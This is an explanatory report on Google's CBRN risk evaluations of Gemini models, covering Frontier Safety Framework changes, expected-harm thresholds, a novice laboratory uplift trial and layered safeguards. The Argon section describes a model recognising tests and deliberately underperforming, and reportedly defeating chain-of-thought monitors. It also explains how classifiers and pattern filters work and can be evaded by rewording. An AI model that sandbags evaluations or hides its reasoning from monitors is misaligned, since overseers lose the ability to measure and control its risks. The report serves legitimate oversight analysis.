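The study's few conversations are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often Gemini fails. Richter worked alone and used a Gemini agent to confirm his description of the conversations. He chose Gemini for the longer conversations because it already seemed the most concerning, so they don't show how it compares with other chatbots. He acknowledged that some of the information was easy to find elsewhere, and he did not test whether the answers would help anyone more than a web search.

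Google responded that month to similar findings in the New York Times, not to Richter's study. Biosecurity experts had told the newspaper that several chatbots gave them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The companies acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

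The point about public information is only a partial answer, because Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave some uplift over searching open sources. The claim that the model's answers do not enable real-world harm is more important, and it needs evidence about what people can do with those answers.

### What Google said in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug discovery company, announced a joint programme on biological threats. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a safety process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, much like the one on the Deep Think card.

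A longer update, reported by AI News (2026), gave more detail. Google trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests while trying not to refuse legitimate science. It flags dangerous use in real time with classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, and probes, which look for signs of risk in a model's internal activity. It also searches its logs for subtler patterns of misuse. The Deep Think card had mentioned real-time safeguards without describing them.

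Google also said it now uses randomised controlled trials alongside expert red-teaming to judge whether Gemini could help someone get past a bottleneck. Such trials could measure the uplift that Google's experts had only estimated for Deep Think. AI News reported no results from the trials.

Google presented its safeguards as unfinished. It planned further work over the following six to twelve months on jailbreaks, on testing AI agents and on gathering intelligence about threats. It also backed mandatory screening by companies that make DNA to order. Such screening could stop an attacker who had used another developer's model, or no model at all.

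Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that the company would not launch a model reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations. She said no model had reached that point. Her promise is firmer than version 2 of the framework, which did not require Google to hold back such a model, though Google still decides which mitigations are appropriate. The company is also giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity groups wider access to its models. Axios reported that Google's framework treats these restricted releases as "low-risk", so choosing whom to trust is itself an important safeguard.

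## Did Deep Think turn out to have reached the critical level?

Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN risk. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that it could not at first rule out that the model had reached this level, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met." The report includes no further details of that analysis.

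"Confirmed" is an odd word because Google had no finding to confirm in August, when it said only that it needed further study. In November it did not say what that study involved, when it ended or what evidence settled the question. New evidence had probably become available by then, because outside testers had given only interim results when Google launched Deep Think, and a laboratory trial that Google cites in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro ended three weeks after the launch. Google does not connect either to its verdict on Deep Think.

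Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, but still reported that it had reached the alert threshold. The later conclusion therefore does not show that the August alert was a mistake.

### Which definition did Google use?

Google changed the definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1 between the alert and the reversal. Google DeepMind published version 3 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about seven weeks after the Deep Think launch.

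| | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | A "low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What help counts | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| What the help must lead to | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
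| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| Recommended security | RAND SL2 | Security level 2, in line with RAND SL2 |

Google does not say in the Gemini 3 Pro report which definition it applied to Deep Think. The sentence after the verdict is about Gemini 3 Pro and begins "Under the updated FSF", which may imply that Google judged Deep Think under the old framework. But version 3 of the framework was in force by November, and Google DeepMind wrote in the same passage that its updated methods more directly assess expected harm.

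If Google used version 2, it found that Deep Think would not substantially increase a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. If it used version 3, it found that Deep Think would not add severe expected harm. In that case, Deep Think could still have met the version 2 definition, because a model could make an attacker much more capable while adding little expected harm.

### What changed in version 3

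The wider range of attackers makes the level easier to reach. A model that is useless to an amateur with a small budget might help a better-equipped group, and that help now counts toward the level. Google does not define "medium resourced".

The switch to expected harm could make the critical level easier or harder to reach, depending on how Google reads "at severe scale". If the phrase describes the attack, any uplift in a severe scenario would add some expected harm and so meet the definition, which no longer contains the words "significantly" and "substantial". If it describes the added expected harm, a small improvement in an attacker's chances would usually not be enough.

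Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro fits the second reading better. Google found that the model provided some uplift by saving time, but judged this "insufficient to lead to additional expected harm at severe scale". It does not say how much expected harm would count as severe.

"Reference scenarios" are specific routes to harm that Google has worked out in advance. Google DeepMind chose them using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and did not publish them. It acknowledged that little historical data exists for estimating the harm, but argued that rough estimates still help it decide which scenarios to prioritise.

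### How a more capable model can fall below the alert

Expected harm is an average that takes account of how likely each outcome is. A simple version of the calculation is:

added expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm from a successful attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people will attempt a certain attack over ten years and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. An older model raises that to 0.3%, and a newer, more capable model raises it to 0.4%.

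| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Compared with no AI | 3 times as likely | 4 times as likely |
| Added expected deaths over ten years | 20 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 40 | 20 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 60 |

Suppose the developer's original rule triggers an alert when a model at least triples an attacker's chance of success, and the older model triggers it. The developer then adopts a new rule that triggers an alert when a model adds at least 100 expected deaths. The newer model does not trigger the new rule, although it is more dangerous than the older model by both measures.

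The new rule may still be the better one, because tripling a chance that is close to zero adds almost no expected deaths.

But the new rule depends on numbers that are very hard to know. If 50 people made the attempt instead of 20, the newer model would add 150 expected deaths and trigger the alert. Adding five better-resourced attackers to the original 20 could also trigger it. If each had a 2% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with the newer model, the model would add another 5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 50 expected deaths, bringing the total to 110.

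A model can also improve in ways that hardly affect an attack. If the newer model's extra knowledge only covered steps that attackers could already manage with the older one, their chance of success would stay at 0.3% and the expected deaths at 40. This is one possible reason why Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold despite scoring higher than Deep Think on some biology questions, and it doesn't require any change of rule.

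### What Google found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold under version 3. Google DeepMind found the model's answers accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not new or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources.

The answers to the open-ended questions were mostly accurate but offered little that an attacker could not already find on the web. They also consistently lacked the detail an attacker would need to act on them. The uplift Google did find was mainly time saved.

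Similarly, expert red-teamers found "minimal uplift" in all four domains. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the possible benefit was largely that the model could summarise public information quickly. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally both accurate and actionable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web.

One group of outside testers examined chemical and biological risks and thought the model might save time for people with technical training. It was of minimal use to people with less training, and sometimes made things worse for them. The testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four ratings, but found its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

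These findings are clearly milder than those for Deep Think, whose experts had reported substantial uplift at some steps. Part of the difference may come from the test. For Gemini 3 Pro, each stage of a scenario came with a short summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone. This gave the experts the same baseline and probably made their judgements more consistent. But if a specialist wrote the summaries, they may have been better than what an attacker would find on their own, which would make the model's contribution look smaller. Google did not say who wrote them, or whether the Deep Think experts had used anything similar.

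Saving attackers time can also increase expected harm, because they can retry a difficult step and more people may attempt an attack. Google judged this effect too small to matter but published no estimate of it.

Google ran the full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited extra tests on the final one. It kept CBRN safeguards on the model as a precaution.

### Better calibration or a moved threshold?

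Google presents the new definition as an improvement in accuracy. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the company "sharpened" its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. It also says that the framework should address risks in proportion to their severity, and that the new version drew on lessons from using the earlier ones.

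This account is well supported. The Deep Think experts disagreed about an attacker's chances of success without the model, and version 2 left it unclear how much that disagreement should matter. The new definition addresses this weakness, because an estimate of expected harm has to include the chance of success without AI.

Google also made some of its rules stricter in version 3, which includes better-resourced attackers and requires a safety case review before any external deployment of a model at a critical level. Version 2 required that review only before general release. Flynn and colleagues said Google would continue to apply safeguards before models reached the critical levels.

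Google's handling of cyber risk is further evidence against a general loosening. Google rewrote its cyber level around expected harm at the same time but still placed Gemini 3 Pro at the cyber alert threshold, so the new wording does not automatically eliminate alerts.

One reason to suspect that Google moved the threshold is that it changed the definition soon after its first CBRN alert, and its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, was then below the threshold despite higher LAB-Bench scores. Google DeepMind linked that result to the new framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". If Gemini 3 Pro had also been below the old threshold, Google could have said so and removed most of the suspicion.

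Google has said whether Deep Think triggered an alert under version 2 and whether Gemini 3 Pro triggered one under version 3. It has not said whether either model would have triggered an alert under the other version. Without at least one of those missing results, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new definition from the difference between the models.

The two explanations are compatible. Expected harm is a better measure of danger than capability alone, and Google may also have raised the level of danger that triggers an alert. The experts found minimal uplift, which suggests that Gemini 3 Pro might have been below the old threshold too. Still, the new definition gives Google more room for judgement, because it depends on private estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how much harm they would do.

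### The laboratory trial

Google also cited a trial in which novices did real laboratory work. The trial compared novices who could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google described it as a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to fund. Google had seen preliminary results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the full results in February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They work mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts that used to be called Panoplia Laboratories, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial. The paper also matches Google's description of the design, the models and the funding, so it almost certainly reports the same trial.

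The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before the researchers randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use the internet and any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

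Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were safe substitutes, and the tasks were separate, so nobody could combine them into something dangerous. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find out which materials and equipment to use.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

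In the AI group, 4 of the 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The table shows the AI group's success as a ratio to the internet group's, so a value above 1 means the AI group did better. The 95% interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the results.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
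| Handling liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that indicates no difference. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was statistically significant, though Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

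The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the core tasks in the table also ends at 2.62, but it is for a different quantity. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

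### What can a result with nine successes rule out?

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI made no difference. Only nine participants succeeded in total, and if two more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. The results make gains that large very unlikely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so it excludes both the planned gain of 21.6 points and the forecast gain of 15.

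The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. A gain of 6.9 points would raise it from 6.6% to 13.5%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had doubled the odds, about 9 or 10 people in the AI group would have been expected to finish instead of 5, a difference that chance could easily hide.

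Whether a modest effect reaches the critical level depends on the other numbers in the calculation. In the invented example, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. If a model made the whole attack 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would add 20 × 0.00042 × 1,000 = 8.4 expected deaths. At 2.62 times, it would add about 32. Both are well below the invented alert level of 100, but more attempts or a deadlier attack could raise either above it. A ratio for one laboratory task also may not apply to a whole attack, since small gains at several steps can multiply.

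### Why did the AI group not do better?

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts per person per day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching a demonstration than by reading.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no better at asking for the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Novices may also have been unable to recognise these mistakes or ask good follow-up questions.

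Participants might have done better if they had used the models more effectively. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be partly right: benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to novices, and the trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve.

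### How much does the trial say about Deep Think?

Google named Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Deep Think, as the Gemini model in the trial. The paper refers to the Gemini 2.5 series and does not list Deep Think among the new models that participants received during the trial, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 models accounted for only about a third of the text that the AI group generated, so the results do not measure the effect of any one company's models.

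The trial is still relevant because Deep Think belongs to the same generation as the models tested, and better reasoning would not obviously make a model better at teaching someone to keep cells alive. But the models in the trial gave the most trouble with DNA assembly, and Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro had each improved on LAB-Bench's questions about planning such work, so a newer model might have helped more.

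The participants also differed from some of the people Google worries about, who may have scientific training but few resources. The trial included no trained users, although the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro thought such users would benefit most. It covered only biology and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Leaving out those steps could skew the results either way, because AI might help people plan them but they would also add practical obstacles.

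For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from advanced models. The METR post similarly says that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overstate or understate AI's real-world effects. It also reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That is reasonable, because the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about what someone with training could do with Deep Think.

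The Frontier Model Forum, to which Google belongs, had a representative on the advisory board that authorised the trial's publication. Staff from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, helped design and run the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind assessment also made it hard for anyone to steer the main result.

### Newer trials

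There is little comparable evidence from newer models. Hong and colleagues described their trial as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, and said that earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a March 2026 commentary, called the trial and another preprint from February the most rigorous attempts yet to study AI biosecurity risk experimentally. AI News gave no results from the Gemini trials that Google mentioned in July 2026.

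A four-person team spent more than a year on the trial, which cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release could release very few models. The post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on every model.

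This would suit a model like Deep Think, which runs on Google's own servers, because Google could tighten the safeguards after launch if a trial found more uplift than expected. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not take the model back. The post also argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, since safeguards take months to build. Google had followed that order with Deep Think, adding safeguards in August and deciding afterwards whether the model had reached the critical level.

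## Have later Gemini models reached the threshold?

By October 2026, Google had not reported that any Gemini model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. Of the models after Deep Think, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, came closest. Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the level for biological information. Less than a year earlier, Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold.

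### The models between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon

Most of the general-purpose models Google released in between belonged to the faster Flash line. Google DeepMind's list of published cards, *Model cards*, gives 17 December 2025 for Gemini 3 Flash, 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 May for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash followed on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September.

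Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks at its release, which made it the most important one for CBRN risk at the time. On 16 July 2026, Helen King told Axios that no critical capability level had been reached, citing the evaluations Google runs throughout development. Her statement covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and the earlier Flash models.

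King's statement does not show how close any of the models came to the critical level. A model can reach the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, as Gemini 3 Pro did for cyber risk. King was also describing Google's own conclusions, not an outside check on them.

The three later Flash models came out after she spoke, and the best evidence about them is indirect. In October, Google described Argon as a significant step up from previous Gemini models in the areas its framework covers, which suggests that the Flash models were further from the critical levels than Argon.

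In August, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card that it had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". This fits the jump in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals that SecureBio measured between May and July. Google's framework allows safeguards before a model reaches any level, so the stronger mitigations do not mean that Google had found a more dangerous model.

Google's list has a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but no separate card for Gemini 3 Deep Think or for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is newer than Argon. Google may have covered either model in another document, since one card sometimes serves several versions. A separate verdict on Gemini 3 Deep Think would still be useful, because the first CBRN alert concerned its predecessor, a version of Gemini that spent longer on each problem.

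### When does Google test a model again?

Google does not run the full set of CBRN tests on every release. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It fully assesses a later version only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

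To check the first condition, Google considers facts such as the model's size and origin, and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second, it may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations.

Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one released. Suppose each of four updates raises a benchmark score by 3 points, and only a gain of 10 points counts as material. None of the updates would count as material when compared with the one before, but the fourth does because it scores 12 points higher than the version Google originally tested.

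The rule works less well if the general benchmarks miss an improvement that matters for weapons. A model could get much better at laboratory problem-solving without a large change in its average score. The second condition also requires Google to judge, before running the full tests, whether new results might change its conclusion.

### A lower level for smaller attacks

Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It kept the version 3 definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1, which is based on additional expected harm at severe scale, but added a tracked capability level below it.

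A model reaches the tracked level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage separates significant harm from severe harm.

An example with invented numbers shows why a lower level is useful. Suppose a model helps with two kinds of attack.

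| | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts over ten years | 50 | 20 |
| Chance of success without AI | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 10% | 0.2% |
| Deaths if an attack succeeds | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra successful attacks expected | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Extra deaths expected | 25 | 20 |

The model doubles the chance of success for both attacks, and the expected deaths are similar. But it would probably lead to at least one additional smaller attack, and almost certainly no additional larger one. A framework that covers only severe harm could leave out the smaller attack completely, whereas a tracked level requires Google to consider it.

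The two levels lead to different obligations.

| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Alert threshold set in advance | Not required | Required |
| Assessment of the risk left after safeguards | Required | Required, with a safety case |
| Internal approval before external release | Required | Required |
| Recommended protection against theft | None specified | Security Level 2+ |

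It makes sense that the tracked level has no alert threshold, because the level is itself a kind of early warning for more serious harm. That warning is imperfect, since a model might help with large biological attacks but add little to small chemical ones, and so could approach the critical level with little warning at the tracked level.

### Stronger protection against theft

Version 3.1 raises the recommended security for models at the critical CBRN level from RAND SL2 to Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks for tampering with training data, and a team that searches for intruders around the clock.

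Version 2 left open the risk that a more capable group would steal a model and pass it on, and the extra measures partly address this.

Security Level 2+ is a recommendation, and Google can accept a different level if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches the protection other companies apply to similar models. Google could also decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

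### How other companies' models affect the decision

Under version 3.1, Google decides whether a model has reached the CBRN level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, it may also consider what people can already do with other companies' models and how well those companies protect their models.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with Google's new model. Another company's model, which has few safeguards, already gives the attacker a 2.8% chance. Google's model triples the attacker's chances compared with no AI, but releasing it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance the attacker already had. Google could conclude both that the model has a dangerous capability and that releasing it adds very little risk.

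This is reasonable for a single company, because strict safeguards on Gemini would achieve little if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, each can point to the others, none has to improve, and the least protected model sets the standard. SecureBio's tests found models that refuse very little, so this is a practical concern.

Google writes in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers apply them. It does not say how much weight it gives to other models, or whether another developer's poorly protected model could be enough to justify weaker safeguards on Gemini.

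### Can Google move the alert threshold?

Version 3.1 also allows Google to respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold if it judges that the model's risks remain acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level.

There are good reasons for such a rule, since a threshold that is too low will produce alerts for harmless models, and people may stop taking the alerts seriously. But Google doesn't publish its criteria for the CBRN alert threshold, so if a later model were below it, outsiders could not tell whether the model was safer or Google had raised the threshold. The flexibility would be much easier to accept if Google announced and explained each change.

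The rules for accepting risk also do not specify what Google must do when it cannot tell whether a model has reached a critical level, as happened with Deep Think. Google can treat such a model as if it had reached the level, as it largely did with Deep Think, but version 3.1 does not explicitly require this.

King promised not to launch a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards, but the framework already required nearly the same thing by then. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google deploys a model at either CBRN level externally. Google DeepMind accepts that such assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

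### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google at first gave Argon only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributed this to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Google planned to offer it to paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers next, and said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

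The biological finding came later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security. The model card has the same date, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared that month.

The public therefore learned of the finding about two weeks after the announcement. Google published Deep Think's card on launch day, but it also opened that model to subscribers immediately. The framework allows Google to make a small release to trusted testers before assessing the model's critical capabilities, if a governance body accepts the risk. The published dates do not show whether Google did this with Argon.

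### What does "approaching" mean?

In a review of the report on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's main finding that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three capability thresholds. These were CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information, the critical level for cyber attacks, and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to undermine human control.

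Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, whereas for Argon it could not rule out that the model was approaching that level. Taken literally, the statement about Argon is much weaker, because a model approaching the level has not reached it, and Google was not certain that Argon was even close.

But Google may have meant something stronger. It said the CBRN threshold indicates a potential for "informational uplift with severe harm potential", and that it had added safeguards in response to the increase in capability. Mowshowitz took the finding to mean Argon had potentially crossed important thresholds. He also reported that the shorter model card "cannot rule out various thresholds", without the word "approaching".

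Google's earlier terms were clearer than "cannot rule out approaching", which could describe a model below the alert threshold, at it, or possibly at the critical level. Google could have avoided the ambiguity by stating separately whether Argon had reached the alert threshold and whether it might have reached the critical level.

The table compares the three verdicts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
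|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Framework version | 2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| CBRN finding | At alert, and Google could not rule out the critical level | Below alert | Google could not rule out that it was approaching the critical level |
| Scope of the finding | CBRN as a whole | CBRN as a whole | Biological information |
| Later conclusion | Critical level not reached | None needed | None in the October summary |

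Gemini 3 Pro and Argon are easier to compare than Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro because Google did not change its definition of the critical level between them, as it had between the earlier pair. The more serious finding for Argon is therefore good evidence of a real increase in capability, especially since Google also reported a significant increase.

It is not conclusive, because Google can change the attack scenarios and the tests without changing the definition. Running the new tests on Gemini 3 Pro as well would show how much of the change came from the model.

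Google's finding is also limited to "biological information", so it concerns only one of the four kinds of weapon and one kind of help. Better information does not automatically enable someone to carry out laboratory work. The critical level requires additional expected harm, so Google would need to show that the information improves an attacker's real chances before it could conclude that Argon had reached it. The laboratory trial with novices is limited evidence on that point, because Argon is more than a year newer than the models those participants used.

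### How much more did Google disclose?

The Argon report is 217 pages long, and a separate model card is 14. Google had described Deep Think's capabilities, tests and safeguards in a single 20-page card. About a dozen pages of the Argon report cover CBRN capabilities, including five on the critical level and a separate assessment of the tracked level.

Google lists "additional static evaluations" after its assessments of the two capability levels. This order suggests that fixed question sets, such as multiple-choice tests, have become less important than they were for Deep Think.

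Google also has sections on independent external testing for CBRN risk and on whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did worse. The second question has become more important because Mowshowitz reports that Argon shows much more awareness of being tested than earlier Gemini models. He found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

A model that recognises tests could look less capable than it is. Suppose it can answer 80% of a set of questions correctly, but recognises 30% of them as test questions and deliberately gets those wrong. It would score 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, and so look less capable than an older model that answers 60% correctly and never gets questions wrong on purpose.

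Deliberate underperformance would usually make a dangerous model look safe, so it gives little reason to doubt Google's warning about Argon and biology. It gives more reason to doubt any reassuring results, such as a finding that the model offers little help with another kind of weapon. It could also make a model that has passed the critical level appear to be only approaching it.

Mowshowitz praised the report's length but found it frustrating, because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He called the table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also accused Google of choosing which of two older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.8 Flash, to compare Argon with so that Argon would always come out ahead. His clearest example concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, rather than CBRN risk.

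Mowshowitz's other concern, which applies directly to the CBRN verdict, is that AI companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this can work in a company with a strong safety culture, and that the three major developers' decisions have so far seemed reasonable. But it fails if the people in charge only want to look safe, and he sees no company willing to commit itself in advance. Google's fuller account of its evidence does not solve that problem, and a written decision rule would do more to address it, even in a much shorter report.

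### The safeguards on Argon

Google described Argon's safeguards more fully than Deep Think's. During training, it filters the data and trains the model towards safe behaviour. When people use the model, several kinds of automated check look for dangerous requests and answers, as Mowshowitz summarises:

- Some classifiers are language models that follow written instructions about what to look for, and Google gives some of them extra training for the task.
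- Other classifiers compare numerical representations of text, which can help them recognise a familiar request in new words.
- Pattern-matching rules search for particular strings of text. They are fast, but a user can often avoid them by changing the wording.
- Probes look for signs of risk in the model's internal activity.
- Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

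Using several kinds of check is better than using one only if they fail in different cases. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, only 1% of those requests will get past both. If the same unusual phrasing gets past both, the full 10% could still get through, in which case the second filter would add nothing.

Chain-of-thought monitoring could be especially useful for dual-use questions, because a request may look like ordinary biology while the model's reasoning shows that it has noticed a dangerous purpose. This works only if the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitors when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google says it avoids training the model directly against the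 monitors, because that could teach it to hide its reasoning.

Google also monitors use after launch and takes action against accounts, as it did with Deep Think.

The Argon report has a section on how well the safeguards cover CBRN risks and another on how well they resist jailbreaks, where Google considers chemical and biological harm separately from cyber attacks. The Deep Think card had no results on coverage or jailbreak resistance. The two sections matter more than further detail about Argon's capabilities, because the case for releasing Argon, like the case for releasing Deep Think, depends on the safeguards.
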